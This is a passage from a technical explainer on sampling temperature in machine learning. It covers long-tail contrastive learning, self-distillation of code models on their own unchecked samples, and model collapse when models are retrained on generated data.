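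If a near neighbour has a similarity of 0.9 and a distant image has a similarity of 0.1, the push from the near one is about 3,000 times as strong at τ = 0.1, but only 2.2 times as strong at τ = 1. If there are a thousand distant images for each near one, the distant images' combined push is about a third of the near one's at τ = 0.1 and 450 times as large at τ = 1.

*Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data* (Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain why high temperatures produce clusters. The model can reduce the loss by separating broad groups, such as cats and parrots, without learning to tell similar images apart. This works well for common classes. A rare class has few images, so the nearest neighbours of each are likely to belong to other classes, and a low temperature helps keep them distinct.

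Kukleva and colleagues tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. When all images shared one temperature, the common class they examined did better at 1.0 and the rare one at 0.1. They then used 1.0 for images from the five most common classes and 0.1 for the rest. The common class kept the benefit of the higher temperature, and the rare class did better than at any single temperature.

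That test requires knowing which classes are rare. Their practical method instead varies the temperature smoothly between 0.1 and 1.0 for all images, in a cycle that repeats every 400 passes through the data. They evaluated the representations by training a simple classifier on a few labelled images per class. With the contrastive method SimCLR, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 71.9% on the unbalanced CIFAR-10, from 25.7% to 28.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 42.6% to 45.2% on a subset of ImageNet. Picking temperatures at random also beat a fixed temperature in one comparison, though by less than the smooth cycle. These scores combine all classes, so they do not show how much of the gain came from rare ones.

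#### Later tests

In *MM-TS*, Sheludzko, Duka and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to captioned images and videos. They varied the temperature in a smooth cycle, and also grouped the captions into 200 clusters and gave larger clusters a higher temperature. The rate of finding the right caption for an image on the first try rose from 50.9% to 54.3% on one benchmark and from 26.9% to 28.4% on another. In a test on kitchen videos, the cycle alone raised average retrieval precision from 43.1% to 48.4%, the cluster adjustment alone raised it to 47.8%, and the two together to 49.2%. Again, the main results are overall scores, not scores for rare concepts.

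Setting a temperature for each class can also have side effects. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a contrastive method that represents each class as a spread of points. Even with a shared temperature, the score responds more strongly to similarity for tightly grouped classes than for diffuse ones. Peng and colleagues tried to even this out with class-specific temperatures, but these also shifted each class's baseline score, and they raised accuracy in only eight of 14 comparisons on unbalanced data. Adjusting the response to similarity without changing the baseline raised accuracy in all 14, by between 0.17 and 1.17 percentage points.

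### Why the same temperature can help or hurt rare classes

In all these losses, a higher temperature spreads the gradient over more of the alternatives. In distillation, those alternatives are classes to which the teacher assigns low probability for a particular image, and they carry information that the labels lack. In contrastive learning, they are mostly distant images that the model can already tell apart, and giving them more weight leaves less for the close comparisons that the model needs to learn a class that is rare in the data.

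Temperature is also a poor tool for correcting how often a model predicts a class. A shared temperature divides every logit by the same number, whereas a class's frequency mostly affects its bias, the constant added to its logit. The student that had never seen a 3 needed a higher bias for that digit, and changing the temperature at inference would not have moved "3" ahead of any digit with a higher logit.

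A developer also can't carry a temperature over from one loss to another. Logits have no fixed range, but contrastive similarities never differ by more than 2. At τ = 1, the push from the nearest possible image is therefore at most 7.4 times as strong as the push from the farthest. A temperature of 1 leaves a language model's probabilities unchanged, but in contrastive learning it is high enough to blur the difference between near and distant images.

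## What does a model learn from one round of training on its own samples?

A model trained on its own samples learns to reproduce the distribution they came from, including the effects of temperature and truncation. If it learned an untruncated distribution perfectly, it would behave like the original model at a different temperature. Real training is imperfect and can do more than change the effective temperature. One round of training on its own unchecked programs raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on a programming benchmark from 42.4% to 55.3%, while the original model scored 43.5% at its best temperature.

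### The product rule

Write T₁ for the training temperature, at which the original model generates the samples, and T₂ for the evaluation temperature, at which the trained model runs. A model that fits untruncated samples exactly gives token i a probability proportional to pᵢ^(1/T₁), where pᵢ is the original probability. Sampling from it at T₂ raises that to the power 1/T₂:

(pᵢ^(1/T₁))^(1/T₂) = pᵢ^(1/(T₁T₂))

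The trained model sampled at T₂ therefore behaves like the original sampled at T₁ × T₂. In the cat example, the original gives "mat", "sofa" and "piano" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that fits samples drawn at T₁ = 2 gives these words probabilities of 0.473, 0.334 and 0.193, and sampling from that model at T₂ = 0.5 restores the original probabilities. If both temperatures are 0.5, the product is 0.25 and "piano" appears about once in 1,400 sentences.

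When T₁ is 1, the target is the model itself, and training has nothing to teach. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, show this from the gradient. Averaged over samples from the model's own distribution, the gradient of the log probability is

Σᵢ pᵢ ∇log pᵢ = Σᵢ ∇pᵢ = ∇1 = 0

Individual samples still push the weights in various directions, but on average the pushes cancel.

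If the sampling program also truncates, keeping only a set S of tokens in some context, a model that fits the samples exactly gives every other token a probability of zero. The product rule then holds among the tokens in S, but no evaluation temperature can raise the other tokens' probabilities above zero.

### Training on unchecked programs

Zhang and colleagues call their method simple self-distillation. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but never ran the programs or compared them with reference solutions. They then trained the same model on the remaining answers with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

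Six models were tested on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems from February to May 2025. The "thinking" models are reasoning models, and the "instruct" models usually answer more directly.

| Model | T₁ | T₂ | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Hard problems, pass@5 before | Hard problems, pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12.7% | 16.2% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
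| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 1.1 | 34.0% | 41.5% | 16.5% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 0.7 | 54.5% | 57.8% | 45.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 0.9 | 42.4% | 55.3% | 31.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 0.7 | 66.1% | 68.2% | 59.7% | 65.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 69.1% | 74.4% | 73.7% | 77.7% |

Every model improved, and the two Qwen instruct models improved most. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, pass@1 rose by 6.5 points on easy problems and 15.3 on hard ones.

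The original models ran at their developers' recommended settings, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for better temperatures for them. The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures they tried. The trained version beat the best of these scores by 11.8 points, and the trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct beat the original's best by 5.8. The gains were much smaller for the thinking models, at 2.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.1 for the 30-billion-parameter one.

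The GPT-OSS-20B result is harder to interpret because the original model ran without truncation, while the trained model ran with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95. Truncation at evaluation may account for part of the 5.3-point gain.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for good settings on LiveCodeBench v6, which could have inflated the scores there somewhat. On 374 problems from an earlier period, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score still rose from 45.8% to 54.3%.

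Training only on programming problems had side effects in the smaller models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell commands. The 30-billion-parameter models mostly stayed within two points of their earlier scores on tasks outside competitive programming.

### Why one temperature cannot suit every token

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after "if n ==", only one token is right, so the model needs precision. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several continuations could lead to different working solutions, so the model needs variety. A low temperature keeps the model precise at locks but makes it choose the same branch at almost every fork. A high temperature adds variety at forks but makes wrong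 tokens more likely at locks.

Suppose that at a lock, the right token has a probability of 90% and 100 wrong tokens have 0.1% each. At a fork, four good tokens have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 10%, and 100 wrong tokens again have 0.1% each.

| Model and sampling settings | Lock: right token | Fork: likeliest good token | Fork: least likely good token | Fork: all wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
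| Original, T = 0.5 | 99.99% | 64.0% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| Original, T = 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Original, T = 1.5 | 48.2% | 22.2% | 8.8% | 40.9% |
| Trained on truncated samples, T = 1 | 100% | 37.6% | 14.9% | 0% |

The last row is for a model that exactly fits samples drawn at T = 1.5 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.8. These settings keep one token at the lock and four at the fork, because top-p keeps fewer tokens when one dominates.

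The trained model can then run safely at a high temperature. At T = 2, it still chooses the right token at the lock 100% of the time, and the probabilities of the four good tokens at the fork move closer together, to between 20% and 31% each. By the product rule, the comparable temperature for the original model is 3. At that temperature, even with the same top-k and top-p, the original model would choose the right token at the lock only 41% of the time, because flattening the distribution before truncating it lets wrong tokens remain.

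#### The toy simulation

Zhang and colleagues built a small simulation with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. A run succeeds if it has a right token at the start, at a fork and at each of three locks. The right token has a probability of 75% at each lock but only 14.8% at the fork, where a wrong token has 28%. Since every probability is known, they can calculate the chance of success exactly.

With top-p at 0.8, the original model's best success rate was 8.3%, at a temperature of 0.64. Training the model on samples drawn at a temperature of 0.9 and top-p of 0.85 raised its best rate to 13.8%, at a temperature of 2.09. Training also improved the best rate at other top-p thresholds between 0.65 and 0.9, though the smallest gain was 1.4 points.

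After training, only two tokens have any probability at each lock, with 94.8% on the right one. A temperature of 2.09 reduces this to just over 80%, which is barely enough for top-p at 0.8 to remove the wrong token. The model therefore never fails at a lock, but at any higher temperature top-p would keep the wrong token. The gain depends on truncation both when drawing the training samples and when running the trained model.

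The simulated fork also differs from the forks in the explanation. It has only one right token, which the model ranks second, so variety helps by sometimes replacing the model's wrong first choice. In a real program, several branches might work. The simulation shows that the mechanism can raise the success rate, but the size of the increase depends on probabilities that Zhang and colleagues chose.

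Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit the same account. After training, the most likely tokens had a larger share of the total probability. But at higher evaluation temperatures, more tokens remained after truncation than in the original model, and the probability was spread more evenly among them.

### The three terms of the loss

Zhang and colleagues split the training loss into parts that correspond to these effects. For a single context, let S be the set of tokens that survived truncation when the samples were drawn, and K the total probability that the model in training gives to S. Writing T for the training temperature, the loss is

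−log K + (1 − T) × H + T × D + constant

The first term falls as the model moves probability into S. For each token outside S, the gradient on its logit equals its current probability, so training keeps pushing that logit down, and K can approach 1 but never reach it.

H measures how evenly the model spreads its probability within S. It is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, a relative of ordinary entropy:

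H = T/(T − 1) × log Σᵢ rᵢ^(1/T)

where rᵢ is the model's probability for token i, rescaled so that the tokens in S add up to 1. When T is above 1, the factor (1 − T) is negative, so the model lowers its loss by evening out these probabilities. When T is below 1, it lowers its loss by sharpening them. At T = 1, the term disappears.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the model's tempered probabilities within S. It is zero when the tokens in S have the same relative probabilities as in the original model, so it limits how far the second term can even out those probabilities. The two terms balance at the tempered probabilities used to draw the samples.

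At a lock where only one token survives, the second and third terms are zero, so training only removes the tail. At a fork where several tokens survive, all three terms matter. In the example above, the four good tokens start with 44%, 22%, 22% and 11% of the probability within S and end with 38%, 24%, 24% and 15%.

This formula is an exact rearrangement of the ordinary cross-entropy loss. It describes the target distribution of training, but not how closely a real network matches that distribution or what else changes during training.

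### Testing the product rule

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct on untruncated samples drawn at five temperatures from 0.5 to 2, then evaluated each trained model at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. Pairs of training and evaluation temperatures with similar products tended to give similar pass@1 scores. A curve based only on the product accounted for 75% of the variation in scores (R²) and peaked at a product near 1.2.

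Truncating the training samples raised the best score in this comparison to 49.7%, reached with T₁ = 2, T₂ = 1.1 and top-k at 10. All these runs were shorter than the main experiment, which partly explains why none came near 55.3%.

The product rule makes a stronger prediction than this curve can test. If the fit were exact, each model trained on untruncated samples would score the same as the original at the product temperature, so training could never beat sampling the original at a well-chosen temperature.

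#### Training on mostly gibberish

A stress test by Zhang and colleagues gives some evidence against an exact fit. They sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at T = 2 without truncation, and about 62% of the samples contained no usable block of code. One sample began with 12 lines of sensible Python and then turned into a mixture of languages.

The final training loss was 11.29. A model that guessed uniformly among 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen3's vocabulary, would have a loss of 11.9. Most of the training tokens must therefore have been close to random.

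The trained model nevertheless reached 48.1% pass@1 and 64.0% pass@5, compared with 42.4% and 53.5% for the original. On hard problems, pass@5 rose by 13.8 points. These scores were measured at an evaluation temperature of 0.9, with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95. The trained model's performance fell below the original's when the evaluation temperature reached 1.3.

The 48.1% score is the best of 100 combinations of training length and evaluation temperature, so luck may have raised it a little. With ten attempts at each of 131 problems, random variation between attempts gives each score a standard error of at most 1.4 points. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model, and several with settings close to the best combination's scored within about two points of it.

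Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain does not depend mainly on learning from correct programs. That seems right, although the samples still contained useful text. About 37% included reasoning followed by code, and even the failed ones could begin sensibly before turning into gibberish. The model would rarely reach the contexts where the gibberish occurs in normal use, so learning to continue it may do little harm.

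A model that fit these samples exactly would behave like the original model sampled at a temperature of 1.8, with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95. The original scored 43.5% at the best temperature found, which leaves 4.6 points unexplained. However, Zhang and colleagues kept the recommended truncation when they varied the original's temperature, so top-p was 0.8 rather than 0.95. They do not report the original's score at the first set of settings, so the unexplained part could be smaller.

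### What an inexact fit must contribute

Even with truncation, a perfectly trained model would gain nothing beyond what a decoder could achieve with the original model. The decoder would apply the training temperature and truncation to the original model's probabilities, rescale them, and then apply the evaluation settings. The resulting probabilities would exactly match the trained model's in every context.

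Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the decoding settings can't match their method. Their argument covers decoders that apply temperature, top-k and top-p once each, in any order. They also consider truncating first and then applying temperature, but object that the original model's probabilities would still determine which tokens survive. Those probabilities also determine which tokens survive in the training samples, so the objection holds only if training changes the model in ways that exactly fitting the samples' distribution would not.

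The experiments on the original model used only the standard order, which applies temperature before truncation. Running that model with the two-step decoder would show how much of the gain comes from truncating before the final temperature and how much from the inexact fit.

#### Fitting the same samples repeatedly

Repeating the samples is one way real training departs from an exact fit. On the first pass, the samples represent the model's own distribution. By the second pass, the model has already moved towards them, and training pushes it further in the same direction.

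Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured this effect by repeatedly training Qwen3-1.7B on its own short answers to 3,000 trivia questions. They sampled at T = 1, so an exact fit to untruncated samples would change nothing. The table shows how much of its entropy the model kept per round, averaged over four rounds:

| Training | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p at 0.95 | 79.5% |
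| Two passes, no truncation | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p at 0.95 | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p at 0.95 | 94.4% |
| One pass, no truncation | About 100% |

Two passes over half the answers sharpen the model more than one pass over all of them, even though the number of updates is the same, so repetition has an effect beyond the amount of training. The last row comes from a single run, but it matches the prediction that exact samples cause no average change.

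Training probably repeated samples more often in the programming experiment. The instruct models trained for 2,500 batches of 32 sequences, which is about eight passes over 10,000 samples if each sequence held one sample. The thinking models trained for 300 batches, or about one pass. The Qwen instruct models improved more than the thinking models, but they also differed in other ways, including their training temperatures.

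Uniform sharpening cannot explain the gains in programming, since lowering the original model's temperature would sharpen its outputs too. Sharpening also did not make Qwen3-1.7B more accurate. Sumit and colleagues found that its accuracy on a multiple-choice test went from 57.3% to 56.7% after five rounds of the standard procedure.

#### Learning across contexts

When the fit is inexact, what the model learns in one context can also carry over to others. The training data usually contains only one sampled token per context, which is far too little to specify a whole distribution, so the network has to rely on patterns that many contexts share. It might learn, for instance, that a certain kind of wrong token rarely remains after truncation, and then make that kind of token less likely in programs it has never seen. This could change the ranking of tokens, which temperature and truncation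 cannot do.

Training does affect a model's outputs in other contexts, though not always helpfully. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on programming problems, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 4.7% to 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that it often answered the mathematics questions with a block of code instead of a number. Code blocks were common in the training samples, and the model had learned to produce them even where they were inappropriate.

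A similar change might help on programming problems, where code is the right kind of answer. No experiment has yet separated the effect of such better habits from that of the more specific changes at locks and forks. Training on the original model's full temperature-adjusted probabilities, instead of single sampled tokens, would help show how much the gain depends on sampling noise.

### Results from other experiments

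Training on unchecked samples does not always help, even in programming. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own solutions, sampled at T = 0.8 and top-p = 0.95. When they did not filter the solutions for correctness, the trained model did worse than the original on LiveCodeBench v5 and v6.

Filtering the samples reversed the result. Lee and Liang had the model check its own solutions in three ways, repeating the checks up to five times, and kept only the solutions that passed every check. The final version of the method raised Qwen3-4B's combined score on the two benchmarks by 8.3 points without reference solutions.

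The failure without a filter does not directly contradict the earlier experiment, because Lee and Liang used a different version of the model, different problems and a lower training temperature (0.8). Zhang and colleagues used temperatures above 1 for all their Qwen models, which flatten the probabilities among the surviving tokens, whereas 0.8 sharpens them. But Llama also improved with a training temperature of 0.8, so the difference in temperature alone may not explain the failure.

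#### Coding agents

Simple self-distillation also produced a gain at a setting where the theory predicts none. *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for Qwen3.5-4B as a coding agent. The model attempted each of 767 software tasks twice, sampling at T = 1 without truncation, then trained on both successful and failed attempts.

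The share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 44.2% to 47.0%. Reinforcement learning that compared several attempts at each task reached 48.0%. Light and colleagues' main method, which trains the model on its own explanations of past attempts, reached 49.2%.

The 2.8-point gain amounts to 14 of the 500 problems. A single run has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could account for much of the gain. Repeated training on the same attempts is another possible cause, since the 1,534 attempts were enough for only about six updates of 256 each, and any further training would have reused them. The result is weak evidence that an inexact fit can help even when the target is the model itself.

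#### Chemical reactions

In a study of predicting chemical reactions, self-training mostly made a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a reaction. The model first learned from a stronger model's explanations. It then trained on its own correct answers, and finally on pairs of its own answers, one correct and one wrong.

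The two stages of self-training raised the accuracy of a single sample by about 13 percentage points, but raised the share of reactions that the model solved at least once in nine samples by only about 4 points. Before self-training, the model's most common answer out of nine matched or beat a single answer from the final model in eight of the ten larger reaction classes.

A stronger model had even less to gain. A 27-billion-parameter version scored 79.0% before self-training and 79.6% after it, a difference within sampling noise. It was already correct on 85.8% of its samples for the training reactions, so it had few mistakes to learn from.

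The pattern was the opposite in programming, where Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 12.9 points with one attempt and 18.1 with five. One likely reason is that Aneesh and colleagues trained on answers they had checked, which concentrates probability on solutions the model has already found. Zhang and colleagues also kept wrong answers and sampled at T = 1.6, which spreads probability among the tokens that survive truncation. The tasks also differ, since a reaction in the benchmark has one recorded product, while a programming problem can have many working solutions.

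A large gain in pass@5 still doesn't show that a model can solve problems it could never solve before. If its success rate on a problem rises from 2% to 15% per attempt, pass@5 rises from 10% to 56%, but the original model would probably have solved the problem within a few hundred attempts. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers per problem, too few to distinguish problems the original model rarely solves from those it could never solve.

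## Which outputs survive when a model is retrained on its own samples many times?

Common outputs usually survive and rare ones disappear when each new model trains only on samples from the previous one. At T = 1 this happens by chance, because any finite set of samples misses some rare outputs. A temperature below 1 makes rare outputs disappear much faster. A temperature above 1 pushes the surviving outputs, including errors, towards equal shares. Adding real data in every round can stop the losses, but at temperatures other than 1 the model still settles on frequencies that differ from those in the real data.

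Model collapse is the loss of quality and diversity over repeated rounds of retraining. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, divide it into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses the tail of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original distribution and often has much less variety.

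### Loss by chance at T = 1

An output with probability p is absent from N independent samples with probability (1 − p)^N. For "gravel" in the earlier breakfast example, this probability was 37% with 1,000 samples. A model that learned the sample frequencies exactly would give a missing output a probability of zero and never produce it again.

Shumailov and colleagues show that sampling error alone makes collapse inevitable if each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training samples. Eventually, by chance, every sample in a set is the same, and all later models can produce only that output. With real models, error can also arise because the model cannot represent the true distribution or because training fails to find the best fit.

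Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, calculate how fast the loss happens in a single context. Let S be the sum of the squared token probabilities, which is the chance that two draws give the same token. If each model trains on n samples from the one before, the average value of S after m rounds is

S_m = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m × (1 − S₀)

In the cat example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two draws initially differ 54% of the time. With n = 100 samples per round, the rate falls to about 20% after 100 rounds. Seddik and colleagues prove that the average number of rounds until only one token remains grows at least as fast as n and at most as fast as n². In their simulations, it grew roughly in proportion to n.

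When a model is repeatedly retrained on its own samples at T = 1, the chance that a given token is the last one left equals its original probability. Each round of sampling leaves the token's probability unchanged on average, and that probability eventually reaches either 1 or 0, so the share of runs in which it reaches 1 must equal its starting value. "Piano", which starts at 10%, therefore takes over in 10% of runs, and the model then never generates another word in its place.

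This analysis treats every context separately and lets probabilities reach zero. A real network shares patterns between contexts, and its softmax never outputs a zero, so a lost output can sometimes return. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) allows for this by forecasting the chance that coverage of a rare group falls below a threshold within a limited number of retraining rounds.

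The best-known language-model experiment, by Shumailov and colleagues, did not use T = 1. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model, on Wikipedia text, had it write a 64-token continuation for every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. When later rounds included no real data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

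The program generated the continuations by beam search, keeping the five most likely partial texts at each step. The experiment therefore combined chance losses with strong sharpening and can't show how fast collapse happens at T = 1. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each round left only minor degradation.

### Repeated sharpening and flattening

At any temperature other than 1, every round also pushes the distribution in the same direction. If each round replaces the data and the model fits it exactly, the ratio law applies once per round:

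odds after n rounds = (original odds)^((1/T)^n)

For two outputs that start with shares of 60% and 40%, the share of the more common one becomes:

| Temperature | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 64.1% | 91.8% | 99.99994% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 66.5% | 76.2% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.3 | 57.7% | 52.7% | 50.7% |

After ten rounds of retraining on samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7, odds that began at 3 to 2 become 1.7 million to 1. The final model behaves like the original sampled at a temperature of 0.7^10, or about 0.03. After ten rounds at 1.3, odds that began at 1,000 to 1 fall below 2 to 1, so an error from the tail can become more than half as common as the likeliest output.

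With unlimited samples, an evaluation temperature of about 5.9 would undo five rounds of retraining at 0.7. When the number of samples is finite, sharpening makes a rare output more likely to be lost by chance. In the breakfast example, one round at 0.7 cuts the probability of "gravel" from one in 1,000 to about one in 17,000. This raises the chance that a set of 1,000 samples contains no "gravel" from 37% to 94%.

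Sumit and colleagues distinguish between a shift in a model's temperature and a loss of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A single temperature can correct only the shift, and they show how to find that temperature for each round of retraining without labelled data.

Experiments with real models only partly match the formula. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compares six decoding methods over repeated rounds. Greedy decoding and beam search caused the most severe collapse, as the theory predicts. Among the random methods, a temperature of 0.9 gave the most repetitive text, but for GPT-2, T = 1 gave the worst perplexity and text that became very unlike human writing. The formula assumes an exact fit at every round, whereas a real model adds new errors each time, and sampling at T = 1 passes more of them on to the next model.

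Some measured collapse is also an artefact of the software. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, can give every request in a batch the same random draws. A fixed seed then repeats those draws in every generation, so the same phrases keep being selected. When they changed the shared seed in each generation, or gave each request its own seed, about 98% of the four-token sequences from two StableLM models were still unique in the third generation. Without the repeated draws, five models drifted only slowly, although three became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high.

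### When new samples join the old data

Replacing all the data each round is an extreme case. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop that never discards data. The dataset starts with ℓ real samples. Each round adds an output that the model generates at temperature T, then retrains the model on the whole dataset.

The analysis assumes a finite set of possible outputs and a model whose probabilities always stay within a small distance δ of the frequencies in its data. The temperature function must also preserve the ranking of the outputs and either always sharpen the distribution, always flatten it or always leave it unchanged. Marchi and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax temperature meets this condition.

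Write θ(k) for the output frequencies when the dataset has k samples, and τ(θ) for those frequencies after temperature. Each new sample changes the frequencies as follows:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + [τ(θ(k)) − θ(k) + ε(k) + U(k+1)] / (k+1)

The difference τ(θ) − θ is the systematic shift caused by temperature. The term ε is the effect of imperfect training, and U is random sampling error, which averages zero.

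At T = 1 the systematic push is zero. If the training errors also average zero given everything that came before, the total drift stays bounded however many times the model is retrained, and the part due to chance has a variance of roughly 1/ℓ. With a million real samples at the start and perfect training, a 60/40 split would typically end up within about 0.05 percentage points of its starting value. If each round's samples replaced the earlier data instead of being added to it, the same split would eventually become 100/0 or 0/100. The theorem does not bound the drift if the errors consistently favour some outputs, even slightly.

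Above T = 1, the retrained model eventually produces some outputs about equally often and the others almost never. An output's probability can get stuck near zero because the temperature's upward effect may vanish there, so small training errors keep it low. A larger initial dataset makes it more likely that the model will produce all outputs about equally often instead.

Below T = 1, most outputs become very rare and a few dominate. If training is perfectly accurate, one output ends up with nearly all the probability from almost any starting distribution. It is usually the output that was most common at the start, because temperature never changes how outputs rank by probability.

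#### Why accumulation slows the change

Dividing by k + 1 makes each new sample matter less than the one before. As the dataset grows from ℓ to k samples, the steps 1/(ℓ+1), 1/(ℓ+2) and so on add up to about log(k/ℓ), so each doubling of the data can change the distribution about as much as the previous doubling could.

The split changes slowly when new samples are added to the existing data. Solving the equation without its error terms, for a 60/40 split at T = 0.7, gives a dataset that must grow about 130-fold to reach 92/8 and about 2,000-fold to reach 99/1. When each round's samples replace the old data, reaching those splits takes five and seven rounds.

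Marchi and colleagues warn that the web will eventually become useless for training unless someone preserves a copy from before generative models. The theorems describe a limit but don't show how soon it would be reached. If a large shift requires a hundred times as much synthetic text as original text, the limit could be far off.

The theorems also assume that all the real data arrives at the start. Marchi and colleagues note that a limited supply of fresh data would act like another small error in the equation, so the model would still end up close to the same degenerate states. A larger supply can prevent this.

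### Truncated tails and lost skills

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, ask how much a new model can still learn from data with a damaged tail. In their simplest model, the frequencies of facts follow Zipf's law with exponent β. A learner answers a question correctly only if the fact appeared in its training data. If the generator omits every fact beyond rank k, a learner that trains on N samples has an error on real questions of about

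N^−(1−1/β) + k^−(β−1)

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't depend on N. With β = 1.5 and a cut-off at rank 10,000, the error never falls below about 0.8%, however many samples the generator supplies.

Top-k and top-p can cut the tail in this way, and so can chance, because a generator trained on only N₀ samples learns facts only up to a rank of roughly N₀^(1/β), which is about 10,000 for a million samples. Each further generation adds an error term of the same size, so the total error grows linearly with the number of generations.

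Lowering the temperature raises the exponent from β to β/T, which thins the tail but doesn't remove it. The error still falls as data is added, but more slowly. With β = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data at T = 1 and about 20 times as much at T = 0.7.

Dohmatob and colleagues saw skills disappear when they trained transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. The correct answer is 1 a hundred times as often as it is 10. A model trained on correct answers learned new divisors in bursts as training continued. Models trained on another model's answers learned fewer divisors.

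They also fine-tuned Llama2-7B on Wikipedia text over several generations, sampling with T = 0.9 and top-p = 0.9. The first generation's text was still useful for training, but the second generation's was much less so. Mixing in 2% of the original data greatly reduced the damage. Every generation used both a temperature below 1 and top-p truncation, so their effects cannot be separated.

In the simple model, even a small share of real data eventually restores progress. With the same cut-off and 2% real data, the error plateaus until the learner has trained on about 50 million samples, one million of them real, and then starts falling again. Targeted real data can also work, but it must start almost exactly where the generator's coverage of facts ends. If it includes only the very rarest facts, the facts in between are missing and the error stays high. For ordinary text, where many continuations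 are valid, the plateau ends less cleanly, because a model that fits a mixture of real and synthetic text never exactly matches the real text.

### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement and accumulation of training data. They trained GPT-2 and Llama2 models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Each model generated a dataset as large as the original, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it, and the researchers then trained a new model from scratch.

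Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that with replacement, the loss on held-out stories rose at both sampling temperatures they tried, 0.3 and 1, and rose faster at 0.3. With accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell at both temperatures. Because accumulation also gives later models more data, they ran a control in which the synthetic dataset grew just as large but contained no original stories. Performance still declined, but more slowly than with replacement.

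They explain the result with linear regression, in which each model fits a line to noisy values generated by the previous one. If E is the error after the first fit, replacement gives an error of n × E after n rounds. Accumulation gives

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65 × E. The data from round i makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives, and squaring the error turns this into 1/i². The calculation resembles the case of T = 1, because the noise averages zero and nothing pushes the fits in a consistent direction.

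The result at 0.3 and the theorem that a low temperature leads to collapse even when data accumulates can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The change depends on the logarithm of the dataset's size, and a few rounds make the dataset only a few times larger, so the change is small. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026), which proposes training on flattened samples as a remedy, reports a similarly slow decline in a small recurrent network. With accumulated data, the loss worsened by 0.0087 per generation at T = 0.7, about 90 times as fast as at T = 1.

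Average loss can also hide damage to the tail. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates faces, accumulation preserved broad variation, such as differences in gender, but the images lost details such as glasses and accessories. The loss also rose slowly, unlike in the language experiments. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists worse performance on rare entities among the early signs of collapse.

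Simulations by Seddik and colleagues suggest that keeping the oldest data matters more than having several sources. Drawing each training set from a fixed number of recent models delayed total collapse but did not prevent it. When they drew each set from the real data and all past models, only one of 100 runs reached total collapse within 500 generations, even with ten samples per generation.

### How much real data is enough?

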